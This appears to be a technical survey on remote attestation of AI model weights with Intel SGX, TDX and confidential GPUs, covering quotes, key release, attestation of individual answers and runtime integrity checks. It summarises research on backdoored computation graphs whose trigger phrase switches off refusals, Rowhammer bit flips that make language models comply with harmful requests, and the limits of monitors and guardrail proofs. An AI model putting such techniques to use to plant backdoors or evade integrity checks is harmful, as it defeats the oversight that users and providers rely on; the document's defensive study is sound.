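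MRSIGNER is a poor check against model substitution, because the provider who might swap in a cheaper model often also signs the enclave. The provider could build the cheaper model into a new enclave and sign it with the same key, which would produce the same MRSIGNER. A customer who worries about this should check MRENCLAVE, or insist that a party independent of the provider, such as an auditor, signs the enclave.

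### From a local report to Intel's certificate

Attestation begins when enclave code executes the EREPORT instruction. The processor then writes a report that contains MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER, the enclave's attributes, its security version and the processor's patch level. The report also contains REPORTDATA, a 64-byte field that the enclave code can fill with any data. A model server could concatenate a verifier's nonce with the digest of the model's weights, and put the SHA-256 hash of the result in half of this field.

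The processor protects the report with a MAC, using a key that only one chosen enclave on the same machine can get. This lets two enclaves on that machine identify each other, but a hospital or an auditor elsewhere cannot check the report because they cannot get the key.

The quoting enclave, which Intel wrote, verifies the report's MAC and signs the report with an attestation key. This produces the quote, which outsiders can check. Intel (2025) explains in its guide to the quoting software that the enclave derives the attestation key from a processor secret. The enclave can therefore recreate the key after a restart without storing it, and the key changes whenever the relevant patch level does.

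The verifier still needs a reason to trust the attestation key. The quoting enclave puts a digest of its public attestation key into the REPORTDATA of its own report, just as a model server does with a weight digest to attach it to its identity. Another Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, then signs that report with the provisioning certification key (PCK). According to Intel, only enclaves that it has signed can access the PCK.

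The top of the chain is a certificate from Intel for the public half of the PCK. According to Johnson and colleagues, the PCK on a single-processor machine is derived from a secret in the processor's fuses. Intel keeps a copy of that secret, derives the same PCK and publishes the certificate. A server with several processors instead generates a shared secret during setup and sends it to an Intel registration service.

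In both cases Intel holds the secrets needed to recreate the PCK. Intel, or anyone who stole them, could certify a false attestation key and forge a quote for an enclave that never ran. People who rely on SGX therefore trust Intel to guard these secrets as well as to design secure chips.

A verifier works back along this chain:

1. It checks the certificate for the PCK against Intel's root certificate and the lists of revoked certificates.
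2. It checks the PCK's signature on the quoting enclave's report and finds the digest of the attestation key there.
3. It checks the attestation key's signature on the application enclave's report.
4. It compares MRENCLAVE or MRSIGNER with its reference value, confirms that debug mode is off, and examines REPORTDATA.

These signatures don't show when the enclave produced the report. Intel's guide leaves replay protection to the developer, who can provide it by putting the verifier's nonce into REPORTDATA.

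### Checking the patch level

A genuine processor can still have a known security hole, so the verifier also needs to know which patches the processor has. The processor mixes its patch level into the keys it derives. Software can obtain the keys for the machine's current patch level and earlier ones, but not later ones, so an operator can't skip an update and pretend to have installed it.

The verifier compares the patch level in the quote with a signed list from Intel, and Intel's verification library returns one of several results:

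| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| OK | The machine has the latest security patches |
| Configuration needed | The patches are current, but a hardware setting may expose the enclave |
| Software hardening needed | The patches are current, but the enclave's own code must defend against some attacks |
| Out of date | The machine lacks patches |
| Revoked | The attestation key or the machine is no longer valid |

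Intel's strictest policy accepts only "OK", with certificates and lists that have not expired. The verifier decides whether to accept the middle results. "Software hardening needed", for example, is harmless if the enclave's developer has added the defences, but the verifier has to learn that from the developer or the source code.

A cloud company with thousands of servers cannot patch them all on the day Intel publishes an update. Intel's library therefore also returns a date, and the machine has the fixes for every relevant security advisory up to that date. A verifier can use the date to allow a grace period while still requiring the fix for a particular attack. Two careful verifiers can thus disagree about the same valid quote, so a claim that a server "passed attestation" means little without knowing the verifier's policy.

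### The end of EPID and the role of DCAP

Older SGX machines used a different signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which lets a processor sign as a member of a group without revealing which member it is. Verifiers sent the resulting quotes to an Intel service for checking. Intel discontinued every version of that service's interface on April 2, 2025, saying that many of the products that needed it were past the end of their servicing life. Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, which brought large enclaves to servers, never supported EPID.

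Intel now supports only one type of remote attestation for SGX, which uses the chain from the quoting enclave to the PCK certificate. Its software for this, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), includes libraries that create and check quotes. Intel also provides a caching service that stores the certificates and patch lists for a whole data centre, so servers can create and verify quotes without contacting Intel each time.

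DCAP lets anyone run a verifier, so a customer that doesn't trust the cloud company can check quotes on its own computer, even one without SGX. Intel also sells a hosted verifier, Trust Authority, to customers who would rather not run one. Intel expects to stop updating the Windows versions of DCAP and the SGX development kit by the end of 2026. The Linux versions are not affected.

### Two ways to bring in the weights

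A developer can put the weights into the enclave's initial image, as pages that are measured like any others. MRENCLAVE then covers both the weights and the code. The processor does all the hashing, so a verifier does not have to trust any program to measure the weights correctly, which is an advantage over a TPM.

The initial image can also make the weights read-only. The permissions are part of MRENCLAVE, so a verifier can confirm them. If a bug causes the enclave's code to attempt to write to a weight, the processor raises a fault and the weight doesn't change. The protection is weaker against a determined attacker. On newer processors, code inside the enclave can relax the permissions of its own pages, so an attacker who has taken over both that code and the operating system can make the weights writable.

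Putting the weights in the image also has drawbacks. Every new set of weights, even from a minor fine-tune, produces a new MRENCLAVE, so the developer must sign the enclave again and publish a new reference value. The weights also can't be kept secret from the machine's operator because, according to Intel's manual, the enclave's initial code and data come from ordinary, unencrypted memory, where anyone who controls the machine can copy them.

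Alternatively, a small enclave can start with only code and load the weights afterwards. The code copies the weight file into enclave memory, hashes the copy and puts the digest into REPORTDATA. It has to hash the copy inside the enclave because if it hashed the file outside and read it again to load it, the operating system could switch files between the two reads.

With this design, MRENCLAVE covers only the loader, so one audited loader can serve many models. The weights can stay secret, because the owner can send them encrypted and release the key only after a quote shows that the approved loader is running. But the verifier depends on the loader being correct, because the processor signs any 64 bytes the enclave's code supplies. An attacker who exploits a bug in the loader can load one model and report the digest of another, just as a hijacked server can when it reports to a TPM. With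 SGX, though, the attacker has to get inside the enclave first, because only code there can fill in its REPORTDATA.

A compromise is to write the digest of the approved weights into the loader's code and have the loader reject weights that don't match it. MRENCLAVE covers this 32-byte digest, so it identifies the weights indirectly, but the verifier still has to trust the loader to make the comparison.

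| Design | Field that identifies the weights | What new weights require | Can the weights be secret from the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the initial image | MRENCLAVE | New build, signature and reference value | No |
| Loaded later, digest reported | REPORTDATA | New reference digest | Yes |
| Loaded later, digest fixed in the code | MRENCLAVE | New build, signature and reference value | Yes |

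If the weights are public and rarely change, including them in the enclave's initial image gives the simplest proof, as long as the model fits and the startup time is acceptable. A provider with secret weights has to load them after the enclave starts.

All three designs record the weights at only one moment, so none of them closes the gap between checking the weights and using them.

An enclave can be useful even if it keeps nothing secret except its signing key. *CRYPTFLOW* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) runs neural networks with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. The faster protocols assume that every party follows the rules. *CRYPTFLOW* puts each party's code in an enclave, which attests to that code and signs its messages, so the other parties can detect cheating.

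They assume that the operating system can see everything in the enclave, including user data, and rely on SGX only for attestation and signing. The enclaves made their neural network protocol at most three times slower. Someone who serves public weights and handles no private data could make the same assumption.

### Sealing and rollback

Enclave memory is temporary, because the processor loses the key that encrypts it when the machine powers down. To keep secret weights, or the key that decrypts them, between runs, an enclave can seal them. It requests a key from the processor, encrypts the data with it and gives the encrypted file to the operating system to store. The processor derives the sealing key from its own secret and the enclave's identity. The identity serves the same purpose as the PCR values in TPM sealing.

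The developer chooses which identity the sealing key is based on. A key based on MRENCLAVE is available only to the exact same build, so an updated enclave cannot open its earlier files unless the developer arranges to transfer them. A key based on MRSIGNER is available to other enclaves with the same signer and product number. Later security versions can open files from earlier ones, but not the reverse. Using MRSIGNER avoids the update problem that affects sealing to a TPM's registers, but it requires trusting everything the signer releases under that product number.

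Sealing does not show whether a file is the latest one. Suppose a hospital's server seals version 1 of a diagnostic model, then seals version 2, which corrects a dangerous error. A malicious operating system keeps the old file and supplies it after the next restart. The processor gives the enclave the same sealing key on every run, so the old file decrypts and passes its integrity check. The enclave has no record of version 2, because the version numbers that protect pages in memory did not survive the restart.

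A record outside the operating system's control helps detect an old weights file. If the enclave reports the digest of its weights and the hospital compares it with the latest reference value, version 1 fails the check. The enclave could also fetch the current version number from a remote service before it opens the file. Raising the enclave's security version doesn't help, because it stops old software from opening new files but still lets new software open old ones.

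A related trick is to start the same enclave twice and give each copy a different sealed file. Both copies have the same MRENCLAVE, so a verifier who checks only that value cannot tell which model a customer will reach.

### Where SGX exists in late 2026

Intel first sold SGX in ordinary desktop and laptop processors. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) reports that Intel announced in 2021 that it would drop the original SGX from its 11th and 12th generation processors, and attributes the decision to the difficulty of making enclaves larger than 256 megabytes. A developer who wants to attest a model on a recent Intel laptop needs another method, such as a TPM.

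Intel still supports SGX on servers. In a support article reviewed in June 2026, Intel lists it for Xeon processors from the third Scalable generation to the current Xeon 6 and 6+, with up to a terabyte of protected memory on two-processor machines. Intel suggests AI workloads as one of its uses.

SGX's method of building enclaves has also spread to other hardware. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TEEVisor, which imitates SGX inside a confidential VM, a virtual machine that the processor protects. TEEVisor uses an AMD processor feature that divides a virtual machine into privilege levels. A monitor at the most privileged level carries out ECREATE, EADD, EEXTEND and EINIT in software, so existing enclave programs can run. Because software, rather than the processor, computes the enclave's digest, a verifier must establish that the monitor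 is genuine before relying on the digest.

### SGX underneath Intel TDX

Many newer deployments on Intel servers use Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) to put the model and its weights in a confidential VM instead of an SGX enclave. TDX protects an entire operating system and its applications, so developers don't have to divide their programs into trusted and untrusted parts.

SGX still signs the evidence for a confidential VM. As Chantasantitam and colleagues describe the process, the VM requests a report on its own state, and the processor protects the report with a MAC. The quoting enclave, a dedicated SGX enclave on the same machine, checks the MAC and issues a signed quote. Software in the VM can put the digest of its weights in the report's own REPORTDATA field, as an enclave would.

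TDX thus needs a working SGX installation even on a server that runs no other enclaves. Intel supplies certificates, revocation lists and patch data for both technologies through the same service. A customer who checks a TDX quote relies on Intel's provisioning secrets just as one who checks an SGX quote does. An attacker who steals a quoting enclave's attestation key can also forge TDX evidence without attacking TDX's own memory protection.

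## How is an attestation tied to particular weights and outputs?

To tie an answer to a model, the software in an enclave or confidential VM has to put digests of the model, the question and the answer into REPORTDATA, the quote field it can fill in. Anything those digests leave out can change without affecting the quote.

### What to measure besides the weights

Weights are grids of numbers, and the model's computation graph specifies which grids to combine and in what order. A safetensors file contains no graph, so the serving program's code has to supply one. Other formats, such as ONNX, store the graph as data and can keep a large model's weights in a separate file.

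An attacker can change a model's behaviour by altering only its computation graph. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) built a backdoor into the ONNX graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. A secret phrase at the start of a prompt switched off the models' refusals. The original models complied with none of a set of harmful requests, while the altered ones complied with 62% and 70%. Without the phrase, the altered models answered normally, and they were only 1.2% slower. The learned weights stayed the same, so a digest of the weights alone would have matched the approved value.

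Schulz and colleagues therefore recommend hashing or signing the whole graph. They also point out that InferONNX, which runs ONNX models in SGX enclaves, assumes the model file it receives is authentic. If that file contained a backdoored graph, SGX would protect it just as it would a clean one.

Tools that optimize a model for particular hardware rewrite its graph, which changes the graph's digest. The developer therefore has to publish the reference digest of the graph that will actually run, and should evaluate that version too. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of one optimizer in which nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy.

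Many deployments also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without changing the original ones. Duddu and He use one to stop models from repeating private text. When they attacked Ministral-8B with hostile prompts about a private document, the base model revealed protected text every time, and the model with the adapter did so 18% of the time. A server that left out the adapter could still report the correct digest of the base weights.

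Quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, also changes the digest, so a quantized model needs its own reference value. Sharif's draft cites research in which attackers succeeded 88.7% of the time in planting malicious weights in quantized models that passed standard security checks. The draft proposes that developers sign both the full-precision and the quantized weights.

The model receives only the numbers the tokenizer produces, so an altered tokenizer can give the model a different text from the one the user typed. Configuration files control settings such as how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Many operators also add a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request. The serving code loads all these files and computes their digests, so the enclave's or VM's own measurement has to include that code.

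The code can combine the digests into one value:

m = H( w ‖ g ‖ a ‖ t ‖ c )

where w, g, a, t and c are the digests of the weights, graph, adapter, tokenizer and configuration. If m is wrong, a verifier who also has the five separate digests can see which component differs.

### The evidence for one answer

Suppose a hospital wants evidence that an approved model wrote a particular answer. The exchange could go like this:

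1. The developer publishes the approved value of m.
2. At startup, the attested code copies the model's files into protected memory, hashes the copies and computes its own m.
3. The hospital sends a prompt x and a fresh nonce n.
4. The model produces an answer y, and the code requests a quote with REPORTDATA = H( n ‖ m ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y) ).
5. The server returns y, m and the quote.
6. The hospital checks the quote, recomputes the hash from its own n and x and the y it received, and compares m with the developer's value.

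The outer hash is necessary because the four values together would take up 128 bytes. Its output fills half of REPORTDATA.

| What the hospital checks | Substitution it exposes |
|---|---|
| MRENCLAVE, or the VM's measurement | A modified server that reports false digests |
| m against the approved value | Different weights, or a different graph, adapter or tokenizer, at loading |
| Digest of the input | A prompt that someone altered before it reached the model |
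| Digest of the output | An answer that someone altered after the model wrote it |
| Nonce | An old answer to the same prompt |

Every row except the first depends on the code filling in REPORTDATA correctly. On a server with several models, for instance, a bug could make the code insert the digest of a model other than the one that answered. The evidence should also cover the server's end of the encrypted connection, as in BlindLlama.

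Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested this kind of binding on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where verifiers rely on Amazon rather than Intel. Their enclave ran an AI agent behind a guardrail, a program that screens messages for problems such as unsafe content. The enclave's signed evidence included a hash of the user's message and the agent's response. Verification failed every time they changed a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte of the signed evidence (100 trials) or the response (100 trials).

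However, the enclave sent its model requests to outside services, so the evidence did not cover any model's weights. It also did not show that the answers were safe. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. They warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

Requesting a hardware quote for every answer is relatively slow. Duddu and He instead have the protected code create a signing key, use one quote to certify it, and sign each answer with the key. This reduced attestation overhead by a factor of 13 to 24 in their tests. But the quote ages, so a verifier should request a new one periodically to check whether the machine is still properly patched. Anyone who steals the signing key can also attribute any answer to the approved model until verifiers stop accepting the key.

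One quote can also cover several users. The code hashes each user's request and answer into a leaf of a Merkle tree, and the quote covers the root. Each user receives the few digests needed to check their own leaf. Random values in the leaves stop users from guessing one another's data.

The separate digests of private inputs in the same system include no random value. If an input is short or predictable, such as a positive or negative test result, anyone who sees its digest can hash each possibility and find the match. Duddu and He's claim that these digests reveal nothing about the inputs is therefore too strong.

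Formats for this evidence are still at an early stage. The IETF draft *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026) refers to separate proposals for "attested inference receipts" and for combined evidence from a confidential processor and a confidential GPU.

### Releasing the key only to attested code

With the exchange above, a customer finds out about a wrong model only after it has answered. Key release requires the check to pass before the model can load. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key broker, a service that releases it only to a machine whose evidence matches the owner's policy. This works like TPM sealing, except that a remote service decides whether to release the key.

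In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the model and sets the policy. The machine's operator configures the hardware and launches the VM. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires evidence about the processor, GPU, image, launch configuration and firmware, along with a fresh nonce from the verifier. If anything doesn't match, the broker must withhold the key. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the image contains the inference server and the code that loads the model, and changes to parts that the policy covers can change the broker's decision. The owner may therefore have to update the policy before a routine software update so that the new version can get the key.

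The broker also needs to send the key that decrypts the weights without letting the machine's operator read it. The protected code generates a key pair and includes the public key in its evidence. The broker then encrypts the decryption key with that public key. Only the matching private key can recover it, and that private key never leaves protected memory.

Key release keeps the weights away from unapproved code, but it doesn't show which weights produced an answer. Approved code might have the key to one model but load another, unencrypted one. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public draft, proposes authenticated encryption to protect the integrity of weights. This adds a tag to the encrypted file that nobody can compute without the key, so the loader can detect any change. If the loader refuses every file without a valid tag, it can run only models encrypted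 by somebody with the key. An older version of the model would still pass if the owner had encrypted it with the same key, so each version should have its own key.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open standard for key release called the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes its intended use in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A customer wants to run a confidential model on its own servers, close to its sensitive records, while the model's provider wants only approved software to use the weights. The standard protects the provider's weights from the customer running the machine, whereas most confidential computing protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine.

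*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a broker releases the key to a model's weights. The workload asks the broker for a single-use challenge. It then sends evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running workload and the key for receiving the reply. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, and then encrypts the key to the weights so that only that workload can read it.

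OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds, but the public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but a provider still has to test the actual machines.

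Pogorelec also points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the attestation key is authorized or was extracted from a chip by an attacker. This is particularly serious for key release, because a provider cannot recover weights that a thief has already decrypted, whereas a customer who discovers a forged integrity check can discard the answers. The standard lets providers withdraw access later, but this doesn't help with copies outside the protected machine.

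### Property attestation: Laminator and PAL\*M

A digest identifies a model but does not show how it was trained or how well it performs. Property attestation supplies that information by having protected code carry out an operation, such as training or testing the model, and sign the digests of the inputs and outputs together.

Laminator used Intel SGX to tie attestations to a classifier's weights and outputs. According to *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), the enclave performs the operation, hashes the inputs and outputs, and returns the digests in a quote. Developers can use these quotes to support a model card, a document that describes a model and its performance. But every computation has to stay inside the enclave, which rules out GPUs and training data too large for protected memory.

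PAL\*M extends the method to language models by using an Intel TDX confidential VM with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Its REPORTDATA combines the name of the operation, a challenge, and the digests of the inputs and outputs. To attest a single answer, PAL\*M records digests of the prompt, model, tokenizer and answer, along with the GPU's attestation. For a conversation, it also includes a digest of the earlier messages, because they influence the answer.

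A model's digest can link attestations of different operations. An attestation of fine-tuning contains the digest of the finished model, and an attestation of a benchmark test contains the digest of the tested model and its score. If a customer receives an answer with the same model digest, the customer can connect the answer to the training data and the benchmark score.

Training data raised a check-to-use problem of its own. Large datasets stay on disk, where the machine's operator can alter a record after the VM has hashed the file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when it reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. PAL\*M instead multiplies the records' hashes together:

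MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

where d₁ to dₙ are the records, h turns each one into a large number, and the multiplication is modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The product doesn't depend on the reading order. Each record's position goes into its hash, so the operator cannot supply record 7 when the program asks for record 3 without changing the result. Chantasantitam and colleagues say the method could also cover weights that a server reads from disk as it needs them, but they tested it only on datasets.

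Hashing the model was the main source of delay for single answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 15-gigabyte model, PAL\*M added about 29 seconds to an inference test that otherwise took 14.5 seconds. It added the same 29 seconds to a session of 50 prompts that otherwise took 227 seconds, an increase of 13%.

### Reusing one digest for every answer

The Trusted Model Environment of Duddu and He, which runs on the same kind of hardware, avoids this expense with its single startup hash of the weights and adapter, which took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The evidence for each answer then has the form

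σ_answer = Sign( H( π ‖ σ_input ‖ σ_model ‖ y ), nonce )

where π is the system prompt, y is the answer, and σ_input and σ_model are the signed statements about the input and the model. Because these statements are inside the hash, nobody can later attach the answer to a different input or model digest.

The system also passes each answer to a monitoring model that checks for leaks of private text. If the monitor finds one, a third model rewrites the answer. The monitor's verdict and the rewrite each get a separate signed statement. A user who receives a rewritten answer has to check the rewriting model's digest too, since that model wrote the final text.

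Suppose such a server loads the approved weights, and a malformed request later exploits a bug in the inference library and overwrites part of one layer. A hospital then sends a prompt and a fresh nonce. The altered model writes an answer, and the protected code signs it together with the digest taken at load time. Every check passes, as with a TPM quote after a change in memory.

Because the weights are inside a TEE, the attack has to come through the serving program. Duddu and He assume that the attested code runs unmodified, but they also allow for users who send malformed messages, a common way to exploit memory bugs. Their system applies stricter checks to private data that doesn't fit in protected memory, comparing it with the committed digest on each access.

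Rehashing the weights for every answer would take about a minute each time, and an attacker who controlled the serving program could still make it report the old digest. Periodic re-checking has the same weakness if the attacker can alter the checker.

### Proof of execution

A proof of execution is evidence that a particular operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. Researchers have developed the idea mainly for small embedded devices, often with special hardware. EVOLVE, which Chantasantitam and colleagues built in their work on output lineage, provides proofs of execution in software inside a confidential VM.

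Before deployment, an extra compiler step rewrites the serving program so that all its memory writes go through a monitor, except writes to a function's local variables, which sit in a separate area. Indirect calls, in which the program looks up the next function's address at runtime, also go through the monitor because attackers often hijack programs by changing such addresses. The monitor is part of the VM's firmware, so the VM's measurement covers it.

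When a client requests a model, the monitor authorizes only that model's code, and any library code it uses, to write the output. It also keeps four flags, which record that the operation started, that it finished, that no forbidden write occurred and that no forbidden indirect call occurred. Afterwards it puts the input, the output, the flags and the client's nonce into REPORTDATA. The client should reject the output unless all four flags equal 1.

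For example, a VM might hold a large model and a small one. If a client asks for the large model but an attacker inside the VM gets the small model's code to write the output, the monitor clears the flag for forbidden writes and the client rejects the answer.

EVOLVE gives less protection to the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite weight corruption after measurement as a reason for their work, but their list of forbidden writes covers the input, the output, the flags and the monitor. Unless the weights are in read-only memory, a bug in the large model's own code can overwrite one of them while all four flags stay at 1. The monitor already has access to the address of each such write, so a rule that protects the weights seems feasible, but the paper doesn't describe one.

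With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The slowest network took 3.73 times as long. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so the slowdown is worst for tiny networks that do little arithmetic between writes.

These figures don't show how much overhead EVOLVE would add for a language model. The largest model in the tests took up 29 megabytes, about one five-hundredth the size of the Llama model in the PAL\*M tests, and everything ran on the CPU. The monitor cannot detect writes made by a GPU. NVIDIA's drivers also need an operating system kernel, while EVOLVE's programs run directly on the VM's firmware.

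Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified that the functions behind the monitor's decisions meet their specifications, but did not verify the rest of the monitor. They also exclude side channels, denial of service and physical attacks.

### Attesting everything that enters an enclave

Huang, Kao and colleagues argue in *EXIA* (NDSS security conference, 2026) that attacks on a program's memory start with an input that the user did not expect, since other software cannot write to the enclave directly. EXIA therefore looks for attacks at an earlier point, by attesting every input that the surrounding machine passes to the program.

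In EXIA, a recorder hashes each input before the program receives it and adds the result to a running measurement that also reflects the order of the inputs. The recorder runs inside the TEE at a higher privilege level than the program, so an attacker who takes over the program cannot rewrite the record. The user computes the expected measurement from the inputs they sent and compares it with the measurement returned with the answer. A mismatch shows that the program received different inputs or received them in the wrong order. If an expected input triggers a bug, EXIA treats this as a reliability problem and doesn't report an attack.

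The prototypes run on AMD's confidential VMs and on Penglai, a TEE for RISC-V processors, not on SGX. EXIA added 0.47% to the training time of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. For inference with two small image classifiers, it added between 0.5% and 18%, depending on how many inputs the program handled at once. Like EVOLVE, EXIA excludes side channels and physical attacks from its threat model.

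EXIA works only if the verifier knows every input the enclave should have received. This suits training on a public dataset, or a hospital that is the only user of its enclave. On a public chatbot, the measurement would also include strangers' requests, so the hospital could not compute the expected value unless all users shared their inputs. Without those inputs, it could not tell the malformed request at noon from any other stranger's message.

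## How can a change to the weights be caught while the model runs?

Catching a change made after loading requires rereading the weights in memory and comparing them with a reference. Evidence from startup cannot reveal the change, because neither a TPM's registers nor a stored digest changes when the weights do. Rereading a large model takes time, so it is worth doing only if such changes are a realistic threat. Since 2020, researchers have shown that an attacker can make them without exploiting any bug in the serving program.

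### Flipping bits without writing to them

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks, so the memory restores it many times a second. If a program accesses one row rapidly enough, cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, and some change value before the memory restores their charge. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write.

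The harm depends on which bit flips. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weight stored as −0.1094 in a 16-bit format. Flipping one of the bits that hold its digits changes it to about −0.117, while flipping the top bit of its exponent, which sets the scale, changes it to −7,168.

Weights rounded to 8-bit integers have no exponent, so a single bit flip usually does little damage. In *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020), flipping 100 random bits in an 8-bit image classifier lowered its accuracy by less than 1%, but flipping 2 to 24 carefully chosen bits reduced each of 12 networks to random guessing within minutes. The attacker had to know the weights and run an ordinary program on the same machine.

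### Attacks on GPUs and language models

*DeepHammer* targeted a computer's main memory, but large models usually run on GPUs, which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They tested five image classifiers with accuracies between 57% and 80%. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight cut each classifier's accuracy to about 0.1% or less, while flipping mantissa bits made almost no difference.

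The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the card's error-correcting code (ECC) had to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Many owners leave it off because it uses about 6.5% of the memory and, in the *GPUHammer* tests, slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. The same attack produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory (HBM2e).

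Bit flips can also change a language model's behaviour without making it obviously worse. Coalson and colleagues found that 5 to 25 flips were enough to make ten open models comply with 80% to 98% of harmful requests, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. They also carried out the attack on an A6000 GPU, where they used two vulnerable memory locations to make five models comply with 69% to 91%. A provider that monitors only benchmark scores would probably miss such a change.

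Other attacks aim to disable the model. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) cites one in which three bit flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to zero. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes flips that trap some language models in endless output, and *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends the method to agents that carry out tasks in several stages.

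Until 2026, turning on ECC stopped the known Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. On four NVIDIA workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) then produced 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fell in the same 16-byte block. ECC cannot repair two flips in a block, and with three it may change the block to another wrong value without reporting an error.

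They caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on an A6000 with ECC on. The GPU stops after such an error, but running programs can still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues also used flips to take full administrative control of the host computer, so someone who can run an ordinary program on the GPU may gain the same control as an attacker who controls the operating system.

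The researchers found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory, but a different access pattern might work on those cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on all four workstation cards with ECC on. That goes further than the paper, in which only the A6000 had ECC on.

According to The Next Web, NVIDIA now advises GPU owners to use ECC, isolate the host's memory, watch for memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. An attacker must be able to run specially written programs on a vulnerable GPU, according to a notice from OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing. A provider that gives each customer a whole GPU is therefore less exposed than one that shares cards, as long as it also keeps untrusted code off the GPUs that serve its models.

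### Where to keep the reference and what reads the weights

Rechecking the weights requires deciding where to store the reference digest, which component reads the live weights, and how often. If the digest is stored beside the weights in ordinary memory, an attacker who can change the weights can also change the digest. A remote verifier can hold the digest instead, or the digest can be built into the checking program, so that the program's own measurement covers it.

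Checking part of a model requires a digest for each block. Cutting a 100-gigabyte model into 10-megabyte blocks produces 10,000 SHA-256 digests, which take up 320 kilobytes and fit easily in an enclave. A checker with very little protected memory can keep just the root of a Merkle tree and verify each block against it.

With a TPM, measured software must read the copy of the weights that the model computes with, since the file on disk stays the same when memory changes. If the software finds an altered block, it extends a register with that block's digest, and the next quote reveals the change. This catches an attacker who has only flipped a few weights, but it fails if the attacker controls the checking software. The checker should therefore run in the hypervisor or somewhere else that the model server's operating system cannot reach.

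In the first of two SGX arrangements, the weights stay in ordinary memory and an enclave in the same process reads and checks them. But the operating system controls which physical memory each address outside the enclave maps to, so it could have the enclave read a clean copy of the weights while the model runs on an altered one. The enclave would then compute the approved digest and sign it without detecting the change. The attacker would need only enough extra memory for a second copy.

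In the second arrangement, the weights are inside the enclave, where the operating system cannot replace pages undetected. The enclave can rehash its memory to find bit flips caused by faulty or attacked hardware. But an attacker who has taken over the serving code can also alter checking code in the same enclave, so the checker needs separate protection. EVOLVE, for example, protects its monitor by placing it in a VM's firmware. Neither arrangement covers weights in a GPU's own memory, which need a check on the GPU side.

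On small devices, a checker can detect an altered model without reading its weights. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) does this by measuring the electrical power that the chip draws. It records the approved model's power use in a trusted setting and compares later runs with it statistically. On a microcontroller with four small networks, power data from five runs was enough to detect every alteration, with no false alarms in 1,600 test cases. Because the measurement comes from outside the device, the device's software cannot pass the check simply by supplying a clean copy of the weights. But the method assumes a device that runs nothing else, and cloud providers do not give customers power measurements.

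### How many blocks to check

Hashing a whole model gives the clearest result, but for a large model it is too slow to repeat constantly. A checker can instead read a random sample in each cycle. If an attacker has altered k of n blocks and the checker reads m of them, the probability that it finds the change is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only unaltered blocks.

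If one of the 100-gigabyte model's 10,000 blocks has been altered and each cycle checks 100 blocks, a cycle misses the change with probability 9,900/10,000, or 99%. If every cycle draws a new sample, the probability of missing it r times in a row is 0.99^r, which first falls below 1% at 459 cycles. At one cycle a minute, that takes more than seven and a half hours.

| Altered blocks | Chance of detection per cycle | Cycles for a 99% chance |
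|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 459 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 92 |
| 25 | 22.2% | 19 |
| 100 | 63.6% | 5 |

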